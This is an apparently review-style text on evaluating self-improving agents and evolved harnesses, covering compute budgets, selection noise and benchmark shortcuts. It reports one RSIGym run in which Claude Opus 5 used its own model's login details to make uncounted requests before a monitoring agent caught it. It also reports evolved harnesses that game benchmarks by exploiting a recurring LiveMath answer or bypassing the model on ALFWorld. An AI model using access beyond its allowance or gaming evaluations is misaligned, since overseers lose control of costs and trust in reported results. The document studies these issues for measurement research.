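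### How the budget can change the winner

The compute for a search can be used for one long run or many short ones, and some methods look good or bad depending on this choice. Suppose method A always reaches 50 points, while method B usually reaches 40 but has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 80. A is better for a single run, since B averages only 44. With 40 runs, B almost certainly reaches 80 at least once. Keeping the best run is legitimate here if the score is exact, as it is for a circle packing.

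Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured this effect for three evolutionary methods on five problems. They ran each method 40 times, or with 40 seeds, for 200 iterations each. From these records they calculated the expected best score for every combination of $k$ seeds and $t$ iterations:

$$\mathbb E\left[\max_{1\le i\le k} M_i(t)\right], \qquad B = kt$$

Here $M_i(t)$ is the best score that seed $i$ has reached after $t$ iterations, and $B$ is the budget, counted in proposed programs.

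The ranking often depended on the number of seeds. On Cloudcast, a problem about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, the order changed completely (scores in thousandths, with ranks in brackets):

| Method | 1 seed | 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (1st) | 1.59 (2nd) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (2nd) | 1.52 (3rd) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (3rd) | 1.82 (1st) |

EvoX is the most self-modifying of the three methods because it revises its own rule for selecting programs. A researcher who ran each method once would probably conclude that this ability makes results worse, but after running each 40 times would conclude that it helps.

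The best way to divide a budget also varied. On PRISM, a problem about scheduling language-model requests, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. On a third problem, transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve stopped benefiting from more iterations after 40, although a flaw in that problem's evaluator inflated the scores. Oved and colleagues measured budgets in proposals, not tokens, so any extra model calls a method used to revise its own rules didn't count toward its budget.

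The same choice between one long run and several shorter ones arises for self-modifying agents. The money spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's single long run on SWE-bench might instead have paid for eight runs of ten iterations, and we can't tell from the published score which would have produced the better agent.

### The area under the budget curve

One way to avoid relying on a single budget is to average over all budgets up to a limit. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, do this with the area under the budget curve:

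$$\text{AUBC}(B) = \frac1B\sum_{t=0}^{B-1}F_t, \qquad F_0=0$$

where $F_t$ is the best score that any modified agent has reached after $t$ generations. Suppose two searches of 40 generations both have a best score of 0.20 after the first generation and eventually reach 0.40. If one gets there at generation 10 and the other at generation 30, their areas are 0.345 and 0.245. The measure therefore rewards finding a good agent early, which a comparison of final scores would miss.

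Xie and colleagues added a forecasting program to the hyperagents described earlier. Before the outer loop tests an edit, this program predicts which tasks the new agent will solve. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's, the improver gets one chance to revise the edit. The forecasting program also changes as results come in. On Polyglot, the median area was 0.306, which is 46% higher than the 0.210 for ordinary hyperagents.

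That comparison gives both systems 40 generations, but forecasts and revisions use extra tokens. When Xie and colleagues gave both systems the same total number of tokens for modification and testing, most of the advantage disappeared, leaving a smaller but still useful lead of 10.9%.

The new system's agents also gained 13.25 percentage points over the starting agent on 166 held-out coding tasks, compared with 5.42 for ordinary hyperagents, a difference of about 13 tasks. But these agents came from full runs of 40 generations, so the token match doesn't apply to this result. The experiment is good evidence that forecasting makes self-modification more efficient. It didn't test whether self-modification beats independent sampling, because the baseline throughout was another self-modifying system.

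### Doubling the money

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bigger budget improves results, as it should if the search is short of money. In its environment, a research agent improves a separate model, not itself, by changing that model's training data, training settings and harness. The paper repeated four runs with \$1,000 instead of \$500, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra as research agents on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

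Three of the four scores rose. Astra's gains were small, at 7 attempts out of 300 on SWE-bench and 5 out of 267 on Terminal-Bench. Opus gained more on SWE-bench, but on Terminal-Bench its spending rose from \$440 to \$869 and its score fell by 6 points. With one run in each condition, any of these differences could be due to chance. No run used its full allowance, so the experiment measures the effect of a larger allowance more than that of higher spending.

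In a separate run, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself with a budget of \$500. It trained several versions and chose one that scored 0.75 on six tasks, up from 0.58. On the full set of 37 tasks, that version scored 0.563, slightly below the original 0.567.

The \$500 covers training, running the target model and calls to other models for data, but not the research agent's own reasoning. An agent can exploit this omission. In one run, Opus 5 found the login details for its own model and used them to send requests, after checking that the requests did not reduce its balance. The researchers stopped the run after 15 requests, worth about six cents, and excluded the run from their results. Meng and colleagues had a second agent watching for such behaviour. Without that kind of monitoring, a budget-matched comparison could be wrong without anyone noticing.

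### When the search pays for itself

The comparisons so far mostly treat the search as a cost of one benchmark result, not as an investment that later tasks can repay. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured both sides of this on streams of tasks that arrive one after another. They recorded each result before the agent could learn from it, and added up two kinds of token use:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{RSI}}$$

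The first term covers solving the tasks. The second, the RSI tax (for recursive self-improvement), covers everything the agent does to improve itself, including edits it later rejects.

They compared an agent that never changes with five methods of updating it. Meta-Harness and RRSI edit the harness, EvoSkill writes reusable skills, and ReasoningBank stores memories. The fifth method is deliberately simple. After every four tasks, the model rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens on the basis of its recent failures, and it doesn't test the new note. These are the results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1:

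| Method | Accuracy | Task tokens (millions) | Improvement tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 69.7% | 185.6 | 0 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.7% | 190.3 | 8.6 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182.3 | 716.5 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187.4 | 418.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184.1 | 578.5 |
| Short note | 78.7% | 214.4 | 0.3 |

The note had the highest accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and stream, and tied for highest in the fourth. It scored 4.7 points higher on average than no updates, with 3.6% more tokens. It also used 66% to 71% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI. Its lead in accuracy is less certain than its token savings, because each setting was run only once and its advantage over Meta-Harness in the table amounts to a single task.

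In the three methods that used the most tokens, testing took most of the tokens spent on improvement, from 75% for Meta-Harness to 94% for RRSI. In one case, Meta-Harness spent about 600,000 tokens testing a candidate that could not be accepted, because the current harness had already solved every task in the test set and only a higher-scoring one could replace it. Depending on the method, between 24% and 64% of the improvement tokens went on harnesses, skills or memories that no later task used.

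Part of this token use comes from how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods to a stream. In the setting above, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions as the test tasks changed, which the original method doesn't do because its test tasks stay fixed. Token counts also overstate the difference in cost if a provider charges less for text the model has already processed.

The paper doesn't calculate a break-even point, but its figures allow a rough one if we spread the improvement tokens evenly over all the tasks. In the table, Meta-Harness used 2.07 million task tokens per task and the note 2.41 million. If both agents stopped updating after the 89 tasks and their cost per task stayed the same, the averages would be:

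| Total number of tasks | Meta-Harness | Short note |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 8.57 million | 2.41 million |
| 1,000 | 2.65 million | 2.41 million |
| 10,000 | 2.13 million | 2.41 million |

Meta-Harness would catch up after about 1,700 tasks. Compared with the agent without updates, it saves much less, roughly 16,000 tokens per task, so it would need around 36,000 tasks to offset the tokens it used through those savings alone. This ignores the seven additional tasks that Meta-Harness solved, which may be worth far more than the tokens. But the agent with the note solved eight more tasks than the agent without updates.

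An update that takes few tokens to produce can save more than that almost immediately. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on the other stream, which has 105 software tasks, writing and revising the note took 0.4 million tokens, and the agent used 23 million fewer tokens on the tasks than it did without updates. At that average rate, the savings exceed the tokens used on the note after two tasks.

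## How selecting the best of many noisy scores inflates a gain

A loop that keeps whatever scores higher can report steady progress without improving anything. Suppose, in an invented example, that a loop makes twenty versions of an agent, that every version has a true success rate of 50%, and that the loop tests each one on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 0.07$$

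or about 7 points, so a score of 43% or 57% is nothing unusual. If the results are independent, the best of twenty such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The winner therefore scores about 63%, which is 13 points too high.

The winner of this search would average only 50% on 50 new tasks. But the best score so far rises as more versions are tested, averaging 50% after one version, 58% after five, 61% after ten and 63% after twenty, so the record looks like learning. If the loop tested each version on 500 tasks, the winner's score would be only about 4 points too high.

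If all sixteen versions of SICA had been equally good, picking the best of their scores on 50 tasks would still have added about 12 points, a third of the rise from 17% to 53%. Luck may well explain some of the rise, but it can't explain all of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's (DGM's) best Polyglot agent scored about 7 points higher on the tasks used in its search than on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the search tasks weren't just easier. Testing promising agents on more tasks, as the DGM does on SWE-bench, reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

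### A model of the keep-if-better step

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. Each generation starts from the current version, called the incumbent. The model writes $K$ candidates, and the loop compares each one with the incumbent on the same $n$ questions, the selection set:

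$$\hat\Delta_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(a'_k,x_i)-r(a,x_i)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the incumbent, $a'_k$ is candidate $k$, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the measured gain. Suppose that, out of 16 questions, a candidate gets three right that the incumbent missed and misses one that the incumbent got right. Its measured gain is 12.5 points, based on just four questions.

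The measured gain consists of the true gain and two errors:

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k$$

The error $c$ is the same for all candidates in a generation, because they are all compared with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those questions, every candidate looks better by comparison. The error $\eta_k$ is specific to candidate $k$.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and $e_\eta$ that of their individual errors. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the measured gain of the best-looking candidate is too high on average by

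$$\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}}\,\kappa_K+\mathbb E[c]$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, about 1.03 for four candidates. On fresh questions, the last term is zero. With $s=3$ points, $e_\eta=4$ points and four candidates, the overstatement is 3.3 points. In the opening example the versions do not differ at all, so $s=0$, and the formula gives the same 13 points as before.

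The inflation is worse when most candidates are harmful, because the loop accepts a harmful candidate only when measurement error makes it look like an improvement. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts the rewrite about 16% of the time, and when it does, the rewrite appears to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average.

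### The gap with 16 and 256 questions

Most candidates in these loops were harmful. Hu and Tang used small Qwen models, and in some runs they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task.

They then ran a preregistered study, with the design and hypotheses fixed before the first run. It covered two models and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting banking messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each condition had eight runs. The loop accepted the best candidate whenever its measured gain was above zero, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Figures in the table are in percentage points, and "excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

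| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The Banking77 runs closely resemble the invented example. With 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, however, the loops found better instructions, and the larger selection set helped them find even better ones.

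Inflation also affects newer models and established optimizers. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an already competent instruction, loops with 16 questions had reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out changes of −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by examining failures, gained 38.8 points in validation on TREC with 16 questions, but only 19.2 on held-out data. The validation scores are the ones GEPA uses to choose a prompt, whereas its developers' published gains come from separate test sets.

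Hu and Tang did not test coding agents. An agent's result on the same task can vary between attempts, and this extra noise would probably increase the inflation.

### How an overrated incumbent blocks later changes

Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 50% but scores 60% on the selection set by luck. Unless it shares the incumbent's lucky answers, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 55% will usually score about 55%, and the loop will reject it. If every generation reuses the same questions, the incumbent keeps its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

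The results fit this account but don't prove it. In the runs with full held-out scores, the share of candidates that seemed to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20, while the share with a positive held-out effect fell only from 50% to 16%. This difference suggests many missed improvements, but nearly all of these late candidates gained less than 1.8 points, which is too little to distinguish reliably from zero with 600 questions.

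Lock-in may even help when most rewrites are harmful. In a small test on TREC, with three runs per condition, Hu and Tang drew new selection questions in every generation. The loop accepted twice as many rewrites, a larger share of them harmful, and the final held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. If the errors are independent, the average candidate has true effect $\mu$, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the total error, the best threshold for a single decision is

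$$\tau^*=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the average rewrite lowers the true score by 5 points, and the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, $s$, is also 5 points. If each measured gain has a standard error of 10 points, the loop should accept only measured gains above 20 points. With 16 times as many questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the threshold to 1.25 points.

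Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules in the preregistered study. These are the results with 16 questions:

| Rule | Condition for accepting the best candidate | Held-out gain compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar test | It beats the incumbent at the 5% significance level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC |
| Select-then-confirm | It wins on half the questions and also beats the incumbent on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average |
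| Bayes gate | Its gain is still positive after a correction based on a pilot run | 2.1 points lower on average |

Neither of the last two rules helped, though their average differences are small enough to be due to chance. The McNemar test was clearly too strict for 16 questions. It accepted only two rewrites in eight TREC runs with the smaller model, so it missed many real improvements.

Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions, and the Bayes gate beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. It accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. The advantage may disappear over whole runs because lock-in already reduces how many candidates greedy acceptance lets through.

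### Gains that repeat because a fault repeats

Testing the winner on new questions exposes a lucky score, but not necessarily a fault in the software that runs the test. Xu and Chen (2026) found this in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, when they examined a harness search around a small model tuned on the biology of ageing. The search had kept a "rescue" in which the harness asked again with thinking switched off if the model used up nearly all its tokens while thinking. The gain held up on a second set of questions.

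An audit then found that the original harness had produced no readable answer in any of 556 cases. Switching thinking off from the start worked about as well as the rescue and used less than half the tokens. Worse, the software had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the earlier conversation. The second test used the same software, so it couldn't reveal this error.

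Xu and Chen followed this up with four preregistered studies. In the first two, turning thinking off gave higher accuracy than capping the thinking budget in 7 of 12 comparisons, mainly because more answers were readable. They also planted six known faults in the evaluation software, one at a time, and found that a replication reproduced the false result in 9 of 20 cases. Comparing the scores with trivial baselines and checking exactly what the model received had exposed the problems in the original search.

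The second study shows why trivial baselines matter. Qwen3-14B scored 20.3% on questions about ageing with thinking off, and GEPA found two harnesses that raised this to about 54%. The gain largely held up on a separate set of questions. But always giving the single best fixed answer would have scored 53.9%, so the model had started far below a trivial baseline and ended up roughly level with it. On questions about mortality, the model went from answering "yes" 16% of the time to more than 94% of the time.

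Not every gain was of this kind. In the third study, GEPA's harnesses beat the constant answer on FPB, a financial sentiment benchmark. But on BoolQ's reading questions, no harness was meaningfully better than switching thinking off, and on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, three of four searches kept their starting harness.

The fourth study tested whether an unbalanced search set pushes a harness towards the common answer. In all four comparisons, models recognised the rarer answer less often after a search with an 80:20 split than after one with a 50:50 split. Xu and Chen treat this result as descriptive because they missed a step in their registered procedure, and they do not claim that imbalance caused the earlier collapse.

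### What better measurement costs

The remedy that needs the fewest evaluations is to test only the first and last versions on fresh questions. Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions, which takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain was only 6.2 points, so one check is still rough. It also corrects only the reported gain and does not improve the search.

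A larger selection set can improve the search too, but scoring a candidate on 256 questions takes 16 times as many evaluations as scoring it on 16. If the total number of evaluations is fixed, fewer are left for finding new candidates. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA had collected 91 programs when it used 16 selection questions and 9 when it used 256. The held-out gains were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points.

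Another option is to avoid selecting by score. Xu, whose agents edited their own 49-line harness, used 60 new tasks in every round and kept each edit that passed basic engineering checks, whatever its score. The loop takes the last version, so no version is chosen because of a lucky score. But the loop also keeps harmful edits that pass the checks, which is how GPT-5.6 Luna ended up below where it started.

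Even an unbiased test of one final agent doesn't show how well another run of the same method would do. Xu repeated the whole evolution three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents averaged 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2% on held-out tasks. Each average was more than 4.5 points above the starting harness, so the gain did not come from one lucky run. But a review that Xu and Chen cite found that only 22% of 90 studies describing their systems as recursive self-improvement examined two or more reruns of the full loop.

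### Measuring the winner again before moving on

A loop can also correct an overrated incumbent while it runs. Tian, Hu and colleagues did this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026). They used DeepPlanning, a benchmark of travel-planning tasks, where the same harness with the same model scored 0.171, 0.096, 0.176 and 0.190 in four runs. They averaged four runs for every measurement and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. Halving that threshold would take about four times as many runs.

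In each round, a separate model, Kimi K3, proposed two edits to the harness. The loop rejected an edit if any of these happened:

- the average score fell by more than 0.02;
- the share of plans scoring at least 0.5 fell by 5 percentage points;
- the share of missing plans or of repeated tool calls rose by 5 percentage points;
- the edit met a condition for undoing it that Kimi K3 had written in advance.

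The loop kept the better of the surviving edits and then ran the new harness four more times. The score from these runs, called an anchor, became the standard for the next round, so a lucky earlier score did not carry over. The rules let through edits with no measurable benefit, and 18 of 26 candidates passed for Qwen3.5-4B.

The final gains persisted on 72 tasks that were not used in the search. Qwen3.5-4B gained 0.143 on the search tasks and 0.133 on the held-out ones, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.056 and 0.119. Selection noise therefore explains little of the improvement. The smaller model's 13 rounds took roughly 7,000 task attempts, and Tian and colleagues did not compare the loop with repeated sampling with the same number of attempts.

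Much of the smaller model's gain came from finishing more tasks. It delivered a plan for 90% of held-out tasks, up from 55%, while plans for tasks it could already finish hardly improved. The edits made the model loop and run out of steps less often but did not fix its poor planning, which is the ceiling in the paper's title. Three weaker models gained nothing measurable because their plans were too poor for finishing more of them to help.

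### Limiting what the loop may change

Machine-learning engineers often limit overfitting by regularisation, which penalises complexity or restricts how far a model can adapt to its training data. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply the idea to harness editing. Their loop may still edit any part of the harness, under these rules:

1. Early candidates may combine three or four separate edits. The limit gradually falls to one, which makes it easier to tell which edit caused a change.
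2. A model reads each edit before testing and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers.
3. The researchers first test the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure the noise. On Terminal-Bench, this came to 3 successes in 178 attempts. A candidate may not score below the best result so far by more than this margin.
4. Extra tokens must pay for themselves. On Terminal-Bench, a candidate with seven more successes could use up to 185% more tokens.
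5. If edits to a component have brought no gain for several rounds, the loop asks the improver to remove them.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related method, SkillEvoReg, that hides random parts of an agent's written instructions while the agent works on training tasks. SkillEvoReg adapts dropout, a standard way to stop a neural network from relying on particular combinations of features.

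Xia and colleagues tested their rules with Claude Opus 4.8 on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. They used 120 tasks for the search and 40 for a held-out test, then tried the final harness on three other workplace benchmarks.

| Harness | Search tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |
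| Evolved without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Evolved without acceptance rules | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Evolved without the rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |

The harness evolved without the rules gained 3.4 points on the search tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 and 3.9. Someone who looked only at the search tasks would therefore choose the harness evolved without the rules. The two did almost equally well on the held-out legal tasks, so RRSI's advantage probably comes more from avoiding edits that help with only one kind of work than from lucky scores.

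RRSI also improved results in other fields. A coding harness evolved on Terminal-Bench gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. In engineering design, the gain on a new benchmark was 4.3 points. Simulators graded that benchmark, so the harness could not have raised its score by producing outputs that a model judge tends to favor.

The rules don't remove the winner's curse from the search itself. The best score so far is the maximum of many noisy results, and the loop never lowers it, so a lucky score can still block later changes. The final harness also uses 55% more tokens per attempt than the original, which may account for part of RRSI's improvement. Extra tokens alone don't guarantee a gain, though, since the harness that evolved without the rules used even more and did worse on the other benchmarks.

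## Splitting a measured gain into shortcuts, extra compute and the remainder

A gain can hold up on new tasks and still come from extra compute, or from a quirk that the new tasks share with the old ones. Ding and colleagues try to separate these explanations by building and scoring two more versions of the harness. They call the method Harness-Delta Attribution, or HDA.

### Four scores and three differences

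HDA starts with two scores on the search set, $S_{\text{old}}$ for the original harness and $S_{\text{new}}$ for the evolved one. Their difference is the measured gain, $\Delta S$. The method then has four steps:

1. Check that the gain is larger than noise. A paired bootstrap draws many random samples of the tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two harnesses on each sample. If the gain isn't statistically significant, the analysis stops here.
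2. Give the original harness as much inference compute as the evolved one uses on average. If the evolved harness makes ten model calls per task and the original makes one, the original might run ten times and take a majority vote. This is the compute-matched baseline, and its score is $S_{\text{matched}}$. If the evolved harness uses no extra compute, the original stays as it is.
3. Search the evolved harness for shortcuts and disable each one with the smallest possible edit. The resulting version scores $S_{\text{clean}}$. A shortcut here is anything that raises the score through a pattern peculiar to the benchmark, such as a stored answer or a threshold fitted to the search tasks.
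4. Score both new versions and split the gain into three differences:

$$\Delta S = \underbrace{(S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{old}})}_{T} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{clean}})}_{O} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{matched}})}_{G}$$

$T$ is the part of the gain that comes from extra compute, $O$ (for overfitting) is the part from detected shortcuts, and $G$ is the remainder. The intermediate scores cancel, so the three always add up to the measured gain, $\Delta S$. An AI agent does most of this analysis from written instructions, and a person reviews how compute was matched and which shortcuts were disabled.

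CREATE, a benchmark of associative creativity, is a simple case. Its score, creative utility, rises with the number and variety of valid answers a model gives to each question. Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own harness and gained 6.9 units. The new prompt set a target of at least eight answers, and new control code started another turn if the model gave fewer than five. Average model calls per question rose from 1.04 to 2.46.

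Ding and colleagues found no shortcut in this harness, so $O=0$. Running the original harness three times per question raised its score by 5.1 units, which leaves a remainder of $G=6.9-5.1=1.8$. Extra compute explains about three quarters of the 6.9-unit gain. The comparison slightly favours the compute explanation, because three runs of the original harness make about 3.1 calls.

### Results on four benchmarks

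Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of benchmark, model and search method. Sixteen used Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code. Six used the method from *SkillOpt* (2026), which edits only a skill (written guidance included in the model's prompt). The other three used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which edits prompts, tools, skills and memory.

In 21 of the 25 settings the gain was significant. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of it and extra compute 14%, which leaves 32%. The two together explained more than half of the gain in 14 settings. Averaging the published shares by benchmark gives very different pictures:

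| Benchmark | Significant gains | Shortcuts | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, so the 54% partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. If each benchmark counted equally, the split would be 44% shortcuts, 22% extra compute and 34% remainder.

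Much more of the gain remains on SWE-bench. The harness for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model gained 33 points, and 94% of that remained, mostly because of code that detects when the harness can't parse the model's commands. The harness for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model gained 27 points from a mixture of changes. One added a message for the model when a command had failed to change any file, which is useful in any repository. Another added a warning about patches with at least 12 added or 8 deleted lines. Ding and colleagues counted this warning as a shortcut because the limits came from the search tasks, and disabling it removed 23% of the gain.

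But a gain that survives this analysis may still fail on new tasks. In two of the five SWE-bench settings, HDA assigned all of the gain to the remainder, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The search gains in these two settings were only four and six tasks out of 48. When the best of many versions scores well partly by luck, the extra points involve neither a shortcut nor extra compute, so they count toward $G$. The bootstrap doesn't correct for this selection. The four-task gain would be weak evidence even without it. If the new harness solved four more tasks and lost none, an exact sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

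### A recurring answer and a program that never calls the model

LiveMath is the multiple-choice benchmark from *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Ding and colleagues cite a different dataset for it, but their split into 35 search, 18 validation and 124 test questions matches the one *WikiSkill* (2026) gives for LiveMathematicianBench. According to the benchmark's website, each question comes from a theorem in a new mathematics paper and has five options, including the correct answer and a weaker statement that is also true.

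The option "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven" appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is the right answer every time. Someone who chose it whenever it appeared and guessed on the other questions would score about 54% on the test without doing any mathematics.

All three search methods found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the sentence and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the model's default choice, and AHE added an instruction about when to pick it. With the Meta-Harness version, the smallest Qwen model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had the recurring option, but only 22 of the other 71.

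*KV-Skill* (2026) explains large gains on LiveMath more favourably, arguing that optimised guidance teaches a procedure of ranking the options by theorem strength and checking the exact conditions. That would be a real skill, and it should also help on questions without the recurring option. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, scored the two groups of questions separately for Qwen3.5-9B with and without an evolved skill. The last row is derived from their figures.

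| Test questions | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 53 with the recurring option | 11.2% | 71.5% |
| 71 without it | 52.7% | 43.7% |
| All 124 | 35.0% | 55.6% |

The overall score rose by more than 20 points, but the model got worse at the questions where the trick doesn't work. At least for this skill, the shortcut explanation fits much better.

In ALFWorld, an agent types commands to do household tasks, such as heating some food and putting it in a given place. With Opus 4.8 as the improver, Meta-Harness reached 100% on the search games for all five models tested. The harness for the smallest model grew from 66 lines to 503 and stopped calling the model. Instead, the harness extracts the object and the destination by matching fixed sentence patterns, looks up where such objects usually are, and follows stored steps, such as taking anything that needs cooling to the fridge.

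This program plays ALFWorld very well, solving 93.3% of the held-out games. But it would score the same with any model, or with none, so the result is no evidence that the agent became more capable.

### Why new tasks from the same benchmark missed both shortcuts

The held-out LiveMath questions contain the same recurring option, so a harness that exploits it does well on them too. Ding and colleagues took more care with ALFWorld, where 95 of the 120 held-out games used a room or a type of task that was absent from the search games. But all the games share sentence patterns, objects and simulator rules. The search games included no cooling tasks, so the fridge recipe probably came from what Opus 4.8 already knew about this well-known benchmark.

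Hiding the answers wouldn't have blocked the LiveMath rule, because the rule needs only the question. Hiding them does stop an agent from reading the answer to a task. Xu, for instance, put reference answers and grading tests in place only after the agent had finished.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, approach the problem from the other side. They leave the harness alone and change the benchmark's format, keeping the tasks, answers and scoring the same. They then measure how much of the evolved harness's lead over the original disappears:

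$$\Delta_b = \big[S_{\text{rel}}(H)-S_{\text{rel}}(H_0)\big]-\big[S_b(H)-S_b(H_0)\big]$$

On the released version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, a harness evolved with the HarnessEvolve method led the original harness by 8.57 points. Its lead fell to 3.81 points when the researchers changed the layout of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool outputs. With 21 tasks and five attempts at each, the lead fell from nine extra successes to four, so this result is only suggestive. The researchers got a clearer result on 208 synthetic accounting tasks in which they had planted shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts cut the evolved harness's lead from 11.70 points to 3.04, a drop of 8.66 points (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9).

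Unlike HDA, this test can reveal a dependence on format that nobody has noticed in the harness's code. However, it covers only the format changes that someone thinks to try. For example, rewording the recurring LiveMath option would defeat Meta-Harness's text match, but a model following SkillOpt's guidance would probably still recognise the option.

### Choosing the final harness on validation tasks

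A standard safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on a separate set of validation tasks. Ding and colleagues tried this in all 16 Meta-Harness settings. The improver received each version's overall validation score but no individual results. They then used held-out tasks to compare the version with the best search score to the one with the best validation score.

Choosing the harness by validation score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and only 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it by 0.4 units on CREATE. The held-out score rose in 10 of the 16 settings and fell in 6. In 14 settings, the harness chosen by validation score still gained less on held-out tasks than the one chosen by search score had gained on search tasks. This comparison puts validation at a disadvantage, because the best search score is inflated even when the harness contains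 no shortcut.

The small effect on LiveMath is unsurprising, because the validation questions also contain the recurring option and a harness that exploits it scores higher on them too. SkillOpt already uses a separate set of tasks to decide which edits to keep, and it still adopted the LiveMath rule.

Validation usually helps to pick something better than the starting point. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) used it to choose skills for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They chose an evolved skill in 11 of them, and nine of these improved the test score. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-5.5 on LiveMath, the model answered two more of 35 validation questions correctly with the chosen skill but seven fewer of 106 test questions.

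### How firm the bounds are

Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ as an upper bound on improvement that generalises, because $G$ includes any shortcut they miss. The remainder $G$ also includes interactions, because HDA adds compute to the original harness and removes shortcuts from the evolved one. If an edit makes extra compute more useful, for example, that benefit counts towards $G$. Measuring the components in a different order would give different shares.

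Neither bound is strict, though. $O$ is too high if disabling a shortcut also breaks something useful. For example, a controller that never calls the model may have no fallback without its tables. A model proposes what counts as a shortcut and a person approves it, but another reviewer might disagree. AHE's instruction for LiveMath was to choose the recurring option if a stronger true statement exists, which is the correct reading of that option. The warning about large patches could be read as ordinary engineering advice.

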